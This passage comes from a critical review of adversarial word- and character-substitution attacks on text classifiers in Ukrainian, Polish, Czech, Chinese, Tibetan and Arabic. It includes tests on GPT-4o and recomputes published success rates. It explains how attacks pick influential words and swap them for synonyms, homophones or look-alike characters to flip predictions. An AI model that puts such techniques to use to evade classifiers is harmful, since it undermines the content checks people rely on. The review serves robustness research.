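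BERT-Attack uses context to propose replacements, but some are related to the original word only by topic. It changed a review of very nice cookies into one of very nice milk, and a headline about Poland and France building a tank into one about Ukraine and France. The ten replacements that most often changed a label include "billion" to "million" and the Lviv region to Donbas. They also include writing out *грн*, the abbreviation for the Ukrainian currency, as *гривень*, which does not change the meaning.

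The ratings seem to apply to individual replacements, but TextFooler changed about four words in an average review. If 51% of replacements are good and they are independent of each other, as Hauser and colleagues assumed for English, all four would be good in about 7% of cases (0.51⁴). The 52.8% success rate against Ukr-RoBERTa would then mean valid attacks on only about 4% of the correctly classified reviews. The true figure may be higher, because good replacements probably cluster in certain texts.

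Star ratings also make it hard to tell whether a changed prediction is an error. Common replacements include *хороший* ("good") for *чудовий* ("wonderful") and *непоганий* ("not bad") for *хороший*. A rater could accept either as a near-synonym, but a reader might also take one star off. In seven of the eight review examples printed in the paper, the predicted rating changes by exactly one star, and some of these changes are arguably correct. Counting only changes of two stars or more would make the test more convincing.

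### The same texts given to GPT-4o

Mudryi and Ignatenko also tested whether texts that had fooled the fine-tuned classifiers would fool GPT-4o, a generative model that has since been superseded. They gave it the original and altered texts with a short instruction and a few labelled examples.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered texts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
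| UA Reviews | TextFooler | 44.00% | 29.00% | 15.00 |
| UA Reviews | BERT-Attack | 28.83% | 21.00% | 7.83 |
| UA News | TextFooler | 61.83% | 61.00% | 0.83 |
| UA News | BERT-Attack | 62.83% | 52.00% | 10.83 |
| UNLP 2025 | TextFooler | 80.00% | 73.12% | 6.88 |
| UNLP 2025 | BERT-Attack | 71.95% | 64.20% | 7.75 |

The abstract gives the drops as 6.9 to 15.0 points, omitting the 0.83-point drop on news. GPT-4o also did badly on the original reviews, which the fine-tuned classifiers had classified correctly. It had seen only four example reviews, so it couldn't learn how Ukrainian shoppers typically use the five-star scale. Its accuracy on reviews therefore depends on its knowledge of this rating convention as well as its understanding of the text.

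The drops also don't distinguish real errors from correct responses to a changed meaning. In most of the rated samples, more than half of the replacements altered the meaning, so a change in the model's answer might be reasonable. Testing GPT-4o's robustness would require a comparison using only texts that people had approved.

The sample sizes are unclear too. The paper reports 200 successful examples for every combination of dataset, victim classifier and attack. But the UNLP test set has only about 380 posts, of which TextFooler fooled each classifier on 124 to 140 and BERT-Attack on fewer than 100. Either the remaining examples came from elsewhere, or the samples were smaller than stated.

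### Polish, Czech and English classifiers

Walkowiak and colleagues compared Polish, Czech and English by attacking the Polish model HerBERT, the Czech RoBERTa model RobeCzech and an English BERT, each on two datasets. They used TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and WordNetTextFooler, a version of TextFooler that takes synonyms from a wordnet instead of word vectors. Wordnets group words by sense, which avoids the problem of antonyms with similar vectors, but they list dictionary forms, so the synonyms must still be inflected.

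Walkowiak and colleagues conclude that TextBugger is the most effective attack, citing both its success rate and its effect on accuracy. In their accuracy table, however, TextFooler causes the larger drop on all six datasets. They use the claim to argue that changing letters may disrupt classifiers more than replacing whole words, but the accuracy results suggest the opposite. No later version seems to have corrected this. The bibliography page *Pawel Walkowiak* lists the study only as a May 2025 preprint, and *Precise Language Deception*, a 2025 paper by Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues, is about a different method for targeted attacks.

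To keep the altered texts close to the originals, they required a semantic similarity of at least 90%, as measured by a sentence encoder. They then scored the accepted texts on word overlap (ROUGE), entailment (using an entailment model) and semantic similarity (using the same sentence encoder). The Czech results, given as averages and standard deviations in percent, show how much these scores can differ. CSFD contains film reviews and CTDC contains news articles.

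| Dataset | Attack | ROUGE | Entailment | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSFD | TextBugger | 87.0 ± 11.5 | 92.4 ± 15.1 | 97.5 ± 1.3 |
| CSFD | TextFooler | 90.1 ± 7.2 | 68.7 ± 29.3 | 97.7 ± 1.4 |
| CSFD | WordNetTextFooler | 96.3 ± 3.6 | 77.4 ± 29.2 | 98.2 ± 1.5 |
| CSFD | BERT-Attack | 91.4 ± 6.2 | 84.2 ± 17.2 | 97.3 ± 1.3 |
| CTDC | TextBugger | 97.7 ± 3.5 | 96.9 ± 6.0 | 98.3 ± 1.2 |
| CTDC | TextFooler | 97.7 ± 2.6 | 81.8 ± 22.2 | 98.1 ± 1.4 |
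| CTDC | WordNetTextFooler | 99.6 ± 0.4 | 95.0 ± 9.7 | 99.1 ± 1.2 |
| CTDC | BERT-Attack | 98.3 ± 1.9 | 92.9 ± 8.8 | 97.9 ± 1.3 |

The semantic scores are all between 97% and 99%, so they hardly distinguish the attacks. The range is narrow partly because every text that the encoder scored below 90% had already been rejected. The entailment scores are more informative. TextFooler's average on the film reviews is only 68.7%, with a standard deviation of 29.3. Walkowiak and colleagues attribute such wide spreads to a group of altered texts that score close to zero. In these texts, a replacement probably changed the meaning but barely changed the sentence vector. Some of the low scores could also be errors by the entailment model.

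They also write that TextBugger consistently produced lower-quality examples than the other attacks. In the Czech results, this is true only of word overlap on film reviews. TextBugger has the highest entailment score on both datasets, and BERT-Attack has the lowest semantic score on both. On Wiki_PL, one of the Polish datasets, the similarity scores for TextFooler and WordNetTextFooler are nearly identical. This is surprising because the two attacks use different sources of synonyms, and it may indicate a copying error.

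Comparing the accuracy drops across languages reveals little about the effect of inflection, because the classifiers and texts also differ. The Czech classifiers had clean accuracies of 83% and 86%, while the Polish and English ones were above 94%. The encoders had different pretraining, and the texts differ in topic and length. An attack on a longer text has more words to try, and each replacement alters a smaller share of the text. That smaller share probably explains why word overlap is higher for the Czech news articles than for the film reviews. A fairer comparison would use translations of the same texts, with one multilingual model as the target.

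### Looking for inflection inside XLM-R

In a second experiment, Walkowiak and colleagues used a single model and parallel texts. They fine-tuned XLM-R on the Polish and English parts of MultiEmo, a collection of consumer reviews labelled for sentiment, and reached 94% accuracy. They then looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections inside the network that can account for most of its performance on a task.

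The search needs pairs of texts that differ as little as possible. Walkowiak and colleagues built three sets of 244 pairs, keeping only pairs in which swapping a noun changed the model's prediction. The replacement noun has the same form in every grammatical case in the syncretic set and changes its ending in the inflectional set. The third set is in English. In one Polish example, about what a children's club offers in the evening, the replacement is either *disco*, which keeps a single form, or *imprezy* ("parties"), an inflected form of *impreza*.

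The method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original and altered texts, and record the signals that pass between its components.
2. For each connection, estimate how much the model's confidence in the correct label would change if that connection carried the signal from the altered text.
3. Keep the connections with the largest effects. The experiment used circuits of 50, 75, 100, 150, 200 and 300 connections.
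4. Test each circuit by running the model on the original text while every connection outside the circuit carries the signal from the altered text.

If the circuit is complete, the model should still give the right answer in step 4. Walkowiak and colleagues then tested the circuits on adversarial examples from all four attacks. The table gives the accuracy of the 50-connection circuits and the average accuracy over the five larger sizes.

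| Texts | Circuit size | Syncretic | Inflectional | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 50 | 70.2% | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| Unattacked | 75 to 300 | 54.8% | 47.7% | 52.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 50 | 67.2% | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| BERT-Attack | 75 to 300 | 51.6% | 52.8% | 45.6% |
| TextBugger | 50 | 56.0% | 85.7% | 77.0% |
| TextBugger | 75 to 300 | 51.5% | 50.5% | 49.4% |
| TextFooler | 50 | 55.0% | 67.5% | 66.7% |
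| TextFooler | 75 to 300 | 49.4% | 52.3% | 51.7% |
| WordNetTextFooler | 50 | 62.1% | 81.9% | 73.4% |
| WordNetTextFooler | 75 to 300 | 47.0% | 54.4% | 49.4% |

Walkowiak and colleagues average over all six sizes. The inflectional circuits then have the highest accuracy under every attack, at 54.8% to 58.6%, and they conclude that components for handling inflection make the model more robust. (Their averages for WordNetTextFooler don't match the individual results. The English one should be 53.4%, not 55.0%.)

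The task has two labels, positive and negative, so guessing on around 250 examples would usually score between 44% and 56%. Most of the larger circuits fall in that range even without an attack. The true range is probably wider, because each text appears about ten times with different words substituted, so there may be only about 25 different texts. If a circuit already fails to classify ordinary reviews, its score under attack doesn't measure robustness.

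A score of 50% could mean slightly more than guessing here. Every altered text in the circuit data changes the model's prediction, so a circuit with no connections should be wrong nearly every time, and one that scores 50% has recovered part of the original signal. But the larger circuits recover less than the ones with 50 connections. Walkowiak and colleagues attribute this to different texts relying on different connections, so adding more can help some texts and harm others. This is also a reason to give little weight to small differences between the averages.

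Only the 50-connection circuits clearly work. Among these, the inflectional circuit already led the English circuit by 3.6 points on unattacked texts. Its lead was 3.1 points under BERT-Attack and 0.8 under TextFooler, but grew to between 8 and 9 points under TextBugger and WordNetTextFooler. This increase is the experiment's best evidence for a protective effect. However, it comes from a single circuit per set, and the unattacked and attacked scores come from different collections of texts.

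All three circuits also come from the same trained network, so the experiment does not compare a model that handles inflection well with one that handles it badly. Walkowiak and colleagues identify five attention heads in the first layer that appear in the inflectional circuit but not in the syncretic one, and suggest these are specific to inflection. But the two sets use different nouns as well as different endings. Polish nouns that never change form, such as *disco*, are mostly loanwords, so the heads could be responding to another property of the words.

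## Chinese and Tibetan

Chinese words don't change form for case, gender or tense, so an attacker can replace one word with another without adjusting the ending. Finding the words is harder, because Chinese has no spaces between them and Tibetan marks the boundaries between syllables but not between words. Some researchers avoid this problem by replacing single characters or syllables, while others first split the text into words with a program.

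### What counts as a word

A Chinese character stands for one syllable and often has its own meaning, but many words have two or more characters. For example, 糟糕 means "terrible", but its second character, 糕, means "cake" on its own. An attack that treated every character as a word might replace 糕 with the character for another kind of pastry, which would turn 糟糕 into nonsense.

A segmenter such as Jieba predicts where words begin and end, but some strings can be split in more than one way. For example, 研究生命 means "to study life" when split into 研究 and 生命, but it can also be split into 研究生 ("graduate student") and 命 ("fate"). If the segmenter chooses the wrong split, the attack program looks up synonyms for words that aren't in the sentence.

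The victim model and the attack program often split text into different units. Chinese BERT tokenizes Chinese text into single characters, so a word segmentation error in the attack program affects only the attack's word ranking, its choice of replacements and the perturbation rate, not how BERT tokenizes the original text.

### White-box attacks on characters, 2020 and 2022

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers*, replaced single characters and so needed no segmenter. Their attack has white-box access. It adds a small shift *e* to the vectors of the characters, then converts each shifted vector back into the nearest real character. The program looks for the shift that minimises

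L(e) = ‖e‖ + c · g(x′)

Here ‖e‖ is the size of the shift, and g(x′) gets smaller as the correct label's score falls relative to that of the highest-scoring wrong label. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two. When the shift is small, most vectors are still closest to their original characters, so only a few characters change.

The attack reduced the accuracy of BERT classifiers to 0%, from 91.8% on news titles (14 topics) and 88.6% on account descriptions from the messaging app WeChat (11 financial categories). It changed an average of only 1.6 to 1.7 characters per title and 2.6 to 4.3 per description, depending on its settings. Replacing two or three characters at random succeeded on only 4.0% of titles and 0.6% of descriptions, so the result depended on choosing the right characters.

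The search doesn't require the new character to be a synonym. In a title about a shop's female owner killed in a robbery, the attack replaced 女 ("female") with 庾, the surname Yu, which changed the prediction from society news to entertainment news. Wang, Pan and colleagues explain that 庾 appeared in the training data only in entertainment stories, as part of a celebrity's name. The altered title has a different meaning, but a reader would still classify it as society news.

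Ten students chose between a correct and an incorrect label for 50 original and 50 altered account descriptions. They correctly labeled 84% of the originals and 80% of the altered texts. The altered texts also reduced accuracy to 56.9% on titles and 55.2% on descriptions for BERT classifiers that the attack program could not access. Texts designed to produce one particular wrong label reduced accuracy further, to 49.1% on titles and 14.3% on descriptions.

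In white-box attacks on Chinese BERT, *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) still used gradients to search, but limited each character to a list of replacements. The lists drew on characters that look or sound similar, WordNet synonyms, and neighbours of the character's BERT vector in context.

| Permitted replacements | News: success | Tokens changed | WeChat: success | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
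| Similar look or sound | 96.6% | 20.1% | 86.0% | 7.2% |
| WordNet synonyms | 15.6% | 16.1% | 32.8% | 5.2% |
| Neighbours in BERT | 95.0% | 17.4% | 96.8% | 5.8% |
| All of these | 99.0% | 15.1% | 98.7% | 4.6% |

WordNet probably did badly because the attack targeted single characters, and a synonym dictionary has few synonyms for a character that is only part of a word. In the black-box setting, the attack using all the lists succeeded on 58.6% of news texts and 54.5% of WeChat descriptions.

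In one convincing example, the attack changed 什么 ("what") to 甚么, another way of writing the same word, and the classifier changed its label for a headline about students overseas from education to entertainment. In a two-label test like the earlier one, people correctly labelled 94.0% of original news texts and 93.7% of altered ones.

Wang, Xu and colleagues wrote that TextFooler and BERT-Attack couldn't be adapted to Chinese because the language lacked resources such as part-of-speech checkers and stop-word filters. A study published the following year adapted the same kind of attack, with a stop-word filter but no part-of-speech check.

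### Adapting the English attacks

Liu, Cai and Qi (2023), in *Expanding Scope*, built black-box attacks on Chinese from the parts of the English ones. Jieba splits the text into words, and the greedy loop described earlier replaces them in order of importance, leaving out stop words. The replacements come from four sources:

- HowNet supplies the five words whose sememes, or units of meaning, are most similar to the original's.
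- XLM-R, used as a masked language model, proposes words that fit the context. Liu and colleagues chose it because it can predict words of several characters, while other common models for Chinese predict one character at a time.
- The same-sound attack picks random characters with the same spelling in Pinyin, the standard transcription of Chinese into Latin letters.
- The look-alike attack picks random characters that share a component with the original.

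A combined attack tries all four at each word. A filter keeps an altered text only if its cosine similarity to the original, measured with the multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder, is above 0.9.

The attacks targeted a BERT classifier of online shopping reviews and a RoBERTa classifier of news texts, both with a validation accuracy of about 90%. The RoBERTa model assigns topics, although the paper calls it an entailment model. Each attack ran on 500 texts. In the table, each arrow points from the result without the similarity threshold to the result with it.

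| Replacements from | Reviews: success (%) | Words changed (%) | News: success (%) | Words changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet | 81.20 → 56.49 | 32.54 → 27.99 | 74.94 → 75.00 | 37.35 → 36.59 |
| XLM-R | 53.67 → 48.03 | 40.33 → 28.71 | 75.40 → 75.79 | 40.88 → 40.93 |
| Same sound | 74.14 → 49.57 | 54.67 → 38.22 | 86.21 → 86.21 | 49.63 → 49.58 |
| Similar look | 43.21 → 31.02 | 45.73 → 36.63 | 60.23 → 59.81 | 46.47 → 46.60 |
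| Combined | 96.00 → 87.50 | 41.05 → 31.74 | 98.16 → 98.02 | 39.06 → 38.74 |

On reviews, the threshold lowered the success rates of the HowNet and same-sound attacks by about 25 points each. It lowered the combined attack's rate by only 8.5 points, probably because that attack could use another source when the encoder rejected a replacement. The paper's introduction reports the combined attack's success rates without the threshold, 96.00% and 98.16%, and describes HowNet and same-sound replacement as significantly more successful than XLM-R. With the threshold, however, same-sound replacement beat XLM-R by only 1.5 points on reviews, and HowNet did slightly worse than XLM-R on news.

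The threshold had almost no effect on news, and text length may explain this. TextAttack, which Qi helped develop, includes a version of TextFooler that skips the sentence-encoder check for texts shorter than 15 words. If the Chinese attacks used the same setting, most news texts would not have been checked. All eight news examples printed in the paper appear to have fewer than 15 words.

Even with the threshold, the attacks changed 28% to 38% of the words in a review, compared with 6% to 22% for TextFooler on the English datasets described earlier. Most of the printed examples change only one or two words, so they look milder than a typical attack.

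### How people rated the altered texts

Four volunteers rated 30 altered texts produced with the threshold from each attack, on a scale from 1 to 5. "Consistency" measured how well the altered text still matched its original label, which is easier to achieve than preserving the whole meaning.

| Replacements from | Reviews: consistency | Fluency | News: consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
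| HowNet | 2.94 | 2.69 | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| XLM-R | 3.41 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 3.90 |
| Same sound | 4.44 | 4.31 | 4.43 | 3.57 |
| Similar look | 3.75 | 3.31 | 3.90 | 3.73 |
| Combined | 3.13 | 2.94 | 2.97 | 3.43 |

On reviews, HowNet had the highest success rate of the four sources and the lowest ratings. Liu and colleagues suggest that the classifiers withstand common synonyms, so the attacks that succeed tend to use far-fetched ones. In one review, an attack using HowNet replaced 失望 ("disappointed") with 万念俱灰, an idiom for losing all hope. The review was still plainly negative, but the idiom is unnatural for describing an online purchase.

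News breaks this pattern. Same-sound replacement had both the highest success rate of any single source and the highest consistency, so a strong attack doesn't have to produce bad texts. (The news ratings contain an error. The reported drop in fluency for the combined attack implies that the originals scored 5.96 out of 5.)

XLM-R's replacements were more fluent, but changes of meaning can be harder to notice in fluent text. In a hotel review, the attack changed 没有Wi-Fi ("no Wi-Fi") to 使用Wi-Fi ("use Wi-Fi"), which removes one of the guest's complaints. The paper's English translation of the altered review still has "There is no WiFi", so a reader who doesn't know Chinese would miss the problem.

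### Removing the word "not"

Unlike synonym replacement, the same-sound attack replaces characters with others that sound alike. Another of the reviews begins 不好 ("not good") and complains about a pungent smell and slow delivery. The classifier was 99% confident that it was negative. The attack replaced 不 ("not") with 部 ("department"), which is also pronounced *bù*, and the first character of 刺鼻 ("pungent") with 词 ("word"). The classifier then classified the review as positive with 89% confidence.

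Replacing 不 ("not") in 不好 ("not good") with its homophone 部 hides the negation from a model that has learned 部 as part of words like "department", leaving only 好 ("good"). A synonym for "not" would preserve the negation. Chinese readers can recover the intended word from its sound, as English readers would with "knot good", and they are used to such mistakes because people who type in Pinyin often pick the wrong character.

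The match isn't always exact. For example, 刺 and 词 have the same Pinyin letters but different tones. Some characters can also be pronounced in several ways, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the program sometimes picks the wrong pronunciation, which can produce a false success.

Place names are similarly vulnerable. The classifier labelled a headline about Olympic champions visiting 澳 as Hong Kong and Macau politics, so the character presumably stood for Macau, although the paper translates it as Australia. When the attack replaced it with 熬 ("endure"), the label changed to sports, which is still a plausible topic for a story about Olympic champions.

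### Training on the attacks

Liu and colleagues then tried adversarial training. They attacked the review classifier on 1,000 training texts and fine-tuned it on the successful examples.

| Replacements from | Success before → after, no threshold (%) | Success before → after, with threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HowNet | 81.20 → 65.05 | 56.49 → 43.30 |
| XLM-R | 53.67 → 36.10 | 48.03 → 38.94 |
| Same sound | 74.14 → 40.83 | 49.57 → 35.86 |
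| Similar look | 43.21 → 30.51 | 31.02 → 15.72 |
| Combined | 96.00 → 77.75 | 87.50 → 60.34 |

The reported fall in attack success of up to 49.32% is a relative change. It refers to the look-alike attack, whose success rate fell from 31.02% to 15.72%, or 15.3 percentage points. The same-sound attack without the threshold had the largest fall in percentage points, at 33.3.

After this training, the combined attack with the threshold still succeeded on 60.34% of texts. The training examples seem to have come from that same combined attack. If so, the classifier had already seen all four kinds of replacement, and the results provide little evidence of how it would handle a new kind. The table also omits clean accuracy after the training, so it isn't clear whether the classifier became worse at ordinary reviews.

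*Chinese BERT Attack Method Based on Masked Language Model* (2024) describes a later attack that measures the importance of each character but replaces whole words, using a masked language model. The attack reduced the accuracy of Chinese BERT to below 40% on two datasets.

### Replacing Tibetan syllables

Tibetan is written with an alphabet, and a mark called a *tsheg* separates the syllables. A word has one or more syllables, and the tsheg looks the same within words as between them, so a program can find the syllables easily but needs a segmenter to find the words. The word བོད་ཡིག ("written Tibetan") has two syllables, and replacing the second can give བོད་སྐད ("spoken Tibetan").

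*Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (Cao, Dawa and colleagues, 2024) describes TSAttacker, an attack that first appeared at a workshop in 2023. TSAttacker replaces single syllables, using a table of 7,652 syllable vectors. The candidates for each syllable are those whose vectors lie within 45° of its own. The attack queries the target classifier with every candidate and keeps the most damaging one for each position. It then ranks the positions much as PWWS does and makes the replacements in that order until the prediction changes. It doesn't check whether the new syllables form a real word or whether the text keeps its meaning.

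The attacks targeted the base and large versions of CINO, a model based on XLM-R that also covers Tibetan and other minority languages of China. The news texts cover 12 topics. The sentiment texts are Chinese posts and reviews that researchers translated into Tibetan.

| Dataset | Average syllables | CINO | Accuracy before → after (%) | Reported success (%) | Average syllables edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
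| News titles | 16 | base | 67.31 → 30.85 | 76.05 | 1.6 |
| News titles | 16 | large | 68.50 → 34.20 | 74.87 | 1.7 |
| News documents | 689 | base | 75.76 → 37.17 | 71.20 | 39.2 |
| News documents | 689 | large | 75.00 → 42.17 | 66.96 | 42.0 |
| Sentiment | 28 | base | 74.30 → 51.90 | 63.80 | 2.9 |
| Sentiment | 28 | large | 77.60 → 51.00 | 65.70 | 2.7 |

The large model lost less accuracy than the base model on both news datasets but more on sentiment.

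The reported success rates don't match the accuracies. On news titles, the attack lowered the base model's clean accuracy of 67.31% by 36.46 points, which would normally mean a success rate of 54%, but the reported rate is 76%. The program probably attacked every text, including those the classifier had already got wrong, and counted any change of prediction as a success.

The sentiment task makes it possible to test this, because with two labels every changed prediction turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Let *a* be the number of right answers that became wrong and *b* the number of wrong answers that became right. For the base model on the 1,000 test texts,

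a + b = 638

a − b = 224

so *a* is 431 and *b* is 207. The classifier had 743 right answers before the attack, so the success rate as defined earlier is 431/743, or 58%. Dividing the accuracy drop by clean accuracy would have given only 30%. The same calculation gives about 59% for the large model, although its figures are out by one text, so the reconstruction may not be exactly right.

The separators between syllables also affect the classifier's accuracy. The news dataset came with spaces in place of the tsheg marks, so Cao and colleagues compared three versions of the text. On titles, the base model's validation accuracy was 66.2% with spaces, 66.0% with nothing between the syllables and 67.6% with the marks restored. On documents, the large model's reported results for the first two versions are identical to the base model's on all seven measures, probably because of a copying error.

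### From syllables to words and look-alikes

A second attack, TSTricker, can replace either syllables or whole words. In *Multi-Granularity Tibetan Textual Adversarial Attack Method Based on Masked Language Model*, Cao, Qun and colleagues (2024) took candidate replacements from two Tibetan BERT models. One has a vocabulary of syllables and their parts, and the other also includes whole words. The segmenter TibetSegEYE finds the words in the text, and each model proposes 50 replacements. Because the models use the context, their suggestions should fit better than TSAttacker's, which don't change with the sentence.

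Cao and colleagues report that TSTricker lowered accuracy by more than 28.70% and changed the prediction for more than 90.60% of texts. The gap between these figures again suggests that the attack included texts the classifier had already misclassified, since changing those predictions can't lower accuracy. Both figures are minimums, and they may also come from different experiments.

The newest of the three attacks, TSCheater (2025), replaces syllables with ones that look similar. Tibetan has many pairs of letters that are easy to confuse, so a reader may overlook the change, as with look-alike characters in Chinese.

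In *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024, revised November 2025), Cao, Sun and colleagues used all three attacks to build AdvTS, a set of human-approved Tibetan adversarial texts. They attacked a Tibetan BERT on news titles and sentiment, then discarded every text whose edit distance was more than 10% of its length. Three annotators rated the rest from 1 to 5, and a text entered the set only if all three gave it a 4 or 5. This rule is stricter than averaging the ratings, because one annotator can reject a text.

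However, the scale mixes appearance with meaning. An annotator could give a 5 if they saw no change after looking carefully for five seconds, or if the meaning seemed unchanged after five seconds of thought. A look-alike syllable might therefore get a 5 for appearance even if it changes the meaning for a close reader.

The small, base and large versions of CINO scored 56.09%, 55.72% and 57.26% on AdvTS, averaged over the two tasks. In the TSAttacker study, the base and large versions averaged 70.8% and 73.1% on unaltered texts from the same two datasets. That suggests a loss of roughly 15 points, but the comparison is inexact because AdvTS contains only a selected part of those datasets and the classifiers may have been trained separately. AdvTS also understates how much an attacker could lower CINO's scores, because the replacements in its texts were chosen to fool a different model.

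## Arabic

Arabic words change form for gender, number and tense, as Polish and Ukrainian words do. The writing system also makes word-level attacks harder, because short words attach to the next word and writers usually leave out short vowels. Spoken dialects differ from the written standard, and people often use them online.

### Attached words, missing vowels and dialects

The written word وبكتابهم means "and with their book" and consists of و ("and"), ب ("with"), كتاب ("book") and هم ("their"). An attack program that deletes this word to measure its importance removes all four parts at once, and a synonym for "book" fits only if it takes the same prefixes and suffix. A segmenter such as Farasa can split these off, but some words have more than one reading. For example, وجد can be the verb "found" or و plus جد, "and a grandfather".

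Arabic marks short vowels with diacritics, small signs above or below the letters. Most everyday text omits them, so كتب can stand for *kataba* ("he wrote"), *kutiba* ("it was written") or *kutub* ("books"), and readers work out which is meant from the context. On a computer, each mark is a separate character. An attacker can therefore add marks without changing the letters, and a tokeniser that keeps the marks may then split the word into unfamiliar pieces.

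News and formal writing use Modern Standard Arabic, while social media posts often use dialects, which have no fixed spelling. The words can also differ. "Now" is الآن in the standard language, دلوقتي in Egyptian and هلأ in Levantine Arabic. A masked language model trained mainly on standard text may suggest a formal word for a casual dialect sentence, which changes the style even if the meaning stays the same.

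### Misspelled words

Many Arabic letters differ only in their dots, such as ت (*t*) and ث (*th*). *Character-level Adversarial Examples in Arabic* (Alshemali and Kalita, 2021) used these pairs to attack a BERT classifier that sorts news articles into seven topics. The attack changed one letter in the most important word of each article and discarded any misspelling that formed another real word. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 67.5%, which implies that the attack succeeded on 25% of the articles the classifier had labeled correctly, even though articles in the dataset averaged 275 words. Changing two letters reduced accuracy only slightly further, to 65.0%.

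Laatyaoui and Saber (2026), in *Adversarial examples in Arabic language*, fine-tuned an English BERT on Arabic book reviews, and it had a clean accuracy of just 74.08%. Imitating common spelling mistakes reduced accuracy by an average of only 3.44%, but this doesn't show that Arabic encoders are robust to misspellings. An English vocabulary probably splits most Arabic words into single letters, so a wrong letter would change only one token. On misspelled Arabic text, *Exploring Character Trigrams for Robust Arabic Text Classification* (2024) reports losses of 2% to 14% for models that use WordPiece, and 0% to 8% for models that use overlapping sequences of three letters.

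### Word replacement in 2023 and 2024

Alshalan and Rekabdar (2023), in *Attacking a Transformer-Based Models for Arabic Language As Low Resources Language (LRL)*, tested word replacement on two Arabic encoder classifiers, AraBERT and CaMeLBERT. Replacing randomly chosen words reduced their accuracy by 7% and 10%, respectively, while replacing influential words first reduced it by 44% and 40%. Alajmi and colleagues later cited the larger drops as 37% and 36%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but replacing influential words first clearly reduced accuracy more than replacing random ones.

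Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, describe their study as the first on word-level attacks in Arabic, although Alshalan and Rekabdar's came out earlier. They attacked AraBERT and two older types of network, WordCNN and WordLSTM, on two datasets. One contains hotel reviews, mostly in standard Arabic, labelled "poor", "fair", "good" or "excellent". The other contains social media posts, mostly in dialect, labelled positive, neutral or negative.

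Alshahrani and colleagues' attack, like TextFooler, ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's output. A second version of AraBERT, which can still predict masked words, then proposes 50 replacements for each important word. A part-of-speech tagger filters these, and a multilingual sentence encoder rejects any altered text whose cosine similarity to the original is below 0.80. They ran the attack on 1,000 texts from each dataset.

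| Victim model | Hotel reviews: labels changed | Mean score before → after | Posts: labels changed | Mean score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 51% | 88.59 → 73.90 | 26% | 90.55 → 63.62 |
| WordCNN | 50% | 32.09 → 32.05 | 30% | 45.15 → 39.31 |
| WordLSTM | 51% | 34.82 → 33.90 | 25% | 47.48 → 41.73 |

What Alshahrani and colleagues call "accuracy" is the average of a model's prediction scores. On hotel reviews, the attack changed half of WordCNN's labels, but this average fell by 0.04 points. WordCNN's reported "accuracy" was 32%, while its ordinary test accuracy was 75%. The conclusion that AraBERT is more vulnerable than the older networks depends on these averages. By the share of labels changed, the three models are about equally vulnerable.

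That share also differs from the usual attack success rate because its divisor includes texts the model had already misclassified. Alshahrani and colleagues argue that removing those texts would turn the test into a white-box attack. But removing them requires only the correct labels, which the researchers already had, and no access to the model's weights. If AraBERT's accuracy on the sample matched its test accuracy of 83% on reviews and 86% on posts, the usual success rate was between 41% and 61% on reviews and between 14% and 30% on posts. The lower limits assume that the attack changed the label of every text the model had misclassified.

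Four native speakers rated 150 altered hotel reviews, 50 for each model attacked. The reviews altered to attack AraBERT averaged about 4.4 out of 5 for similarity of meaning, and their grammar scores were 98% of those for the originals. These ratings are much better than those the English attacks received in the studies described earlier. However, when two labels are close in meaning, a replacement word can be close to the original and still change the correct label. In one example, the attack replaced جيد ("good") with ممتاز ("excellent") at the start of a review, and AraBERT changed its label from "good" to "excellent", which fits the new wording.

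The raters saw no dialect posts, and the printed examples suggest that these were worse than the posts they did see. In one example, الله يرحم نادين ("May God have mercy on Nadine"), said of someone who has died, became الله يحمي نادين ("May God protect Nadine"), and the label changed from negative to positive.

They also tested whether altered texts that fooled one model would fool another, and concluded that AraBERT was the most vulnerable to texts altered to fool other models. But in all twelve comparisons, the second model's accuracy on the original texts and its accuracy on the altered ones add up to 100%, apart from rounding. For example, AraBERT's reported accuracy was 75.51% on the original hotel reviews and 24.48% on those altered to fool WordCNN. Two separately measured accuracies would hardly ever do this, so the figures probably aren't what they are labeled as.

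### Five models on Arabic tweets

Alajmi and colleagues compared five fine-tuned classifiers on one task, deciding whether a tweet is positive or negative. The models learned from different kinds of text:

- AraBERT learned mostly from Modern Standard Arabic.
- MARBERT added dialects, with many tweets in its pretraining text.
- CaMeLBERT learned from classical Arabic, Modern Standard Arabic and dialects.
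- mBERT learned from Wikipedia in 104 languages.
- XLM-T is a version of the multilingual XLM-R with further training on tweets.

The dataset has about 14,700 training and 1,080 test tweets, in standard and dialectal Arabic. Alajmi and colleagues removed punctuation, emojis and non-Arabic characters, then used Farasa to separate prefixes and suffixes from stems. They balanced the two classes, partly by up-sampling, which usually means repeating texts from the smaller class. If copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets, the clean accuracies would be too high, including MARBERT's 99%, which is surprisingly good for tweets.

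The attacks came from an earlier project, Al-Ajmi's *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Arabic Spam Classifiers*, which started with a spam filter that was 99.4% accurate. Two word-level attacks lowered its accuracy by 23% on average, and adding vowel marks lowered it by up to 95%. Combining attacks at several levels lowered it to 0.9%.

### Ranking words with SHAP

Both word-level attacks choose their targets with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. Let v(S) be the model's score for a label when it can see only the words in the set S. The Shapley value of a word *i* is

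φ(i) = average of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S is the set of words that come before *i*, and the average covers every possible order of revealing the words.

Shapley values can detect redundant words that a deletion score misses. Suppose a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", and the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 when at least one of them is present and 0.5 when neither is. Deleting either word alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so both get a deletion score of 0. Each word's Shapley value is 0.2, the average of the 0.4 it adds when it is added first and the 0 it adds when it is added second.

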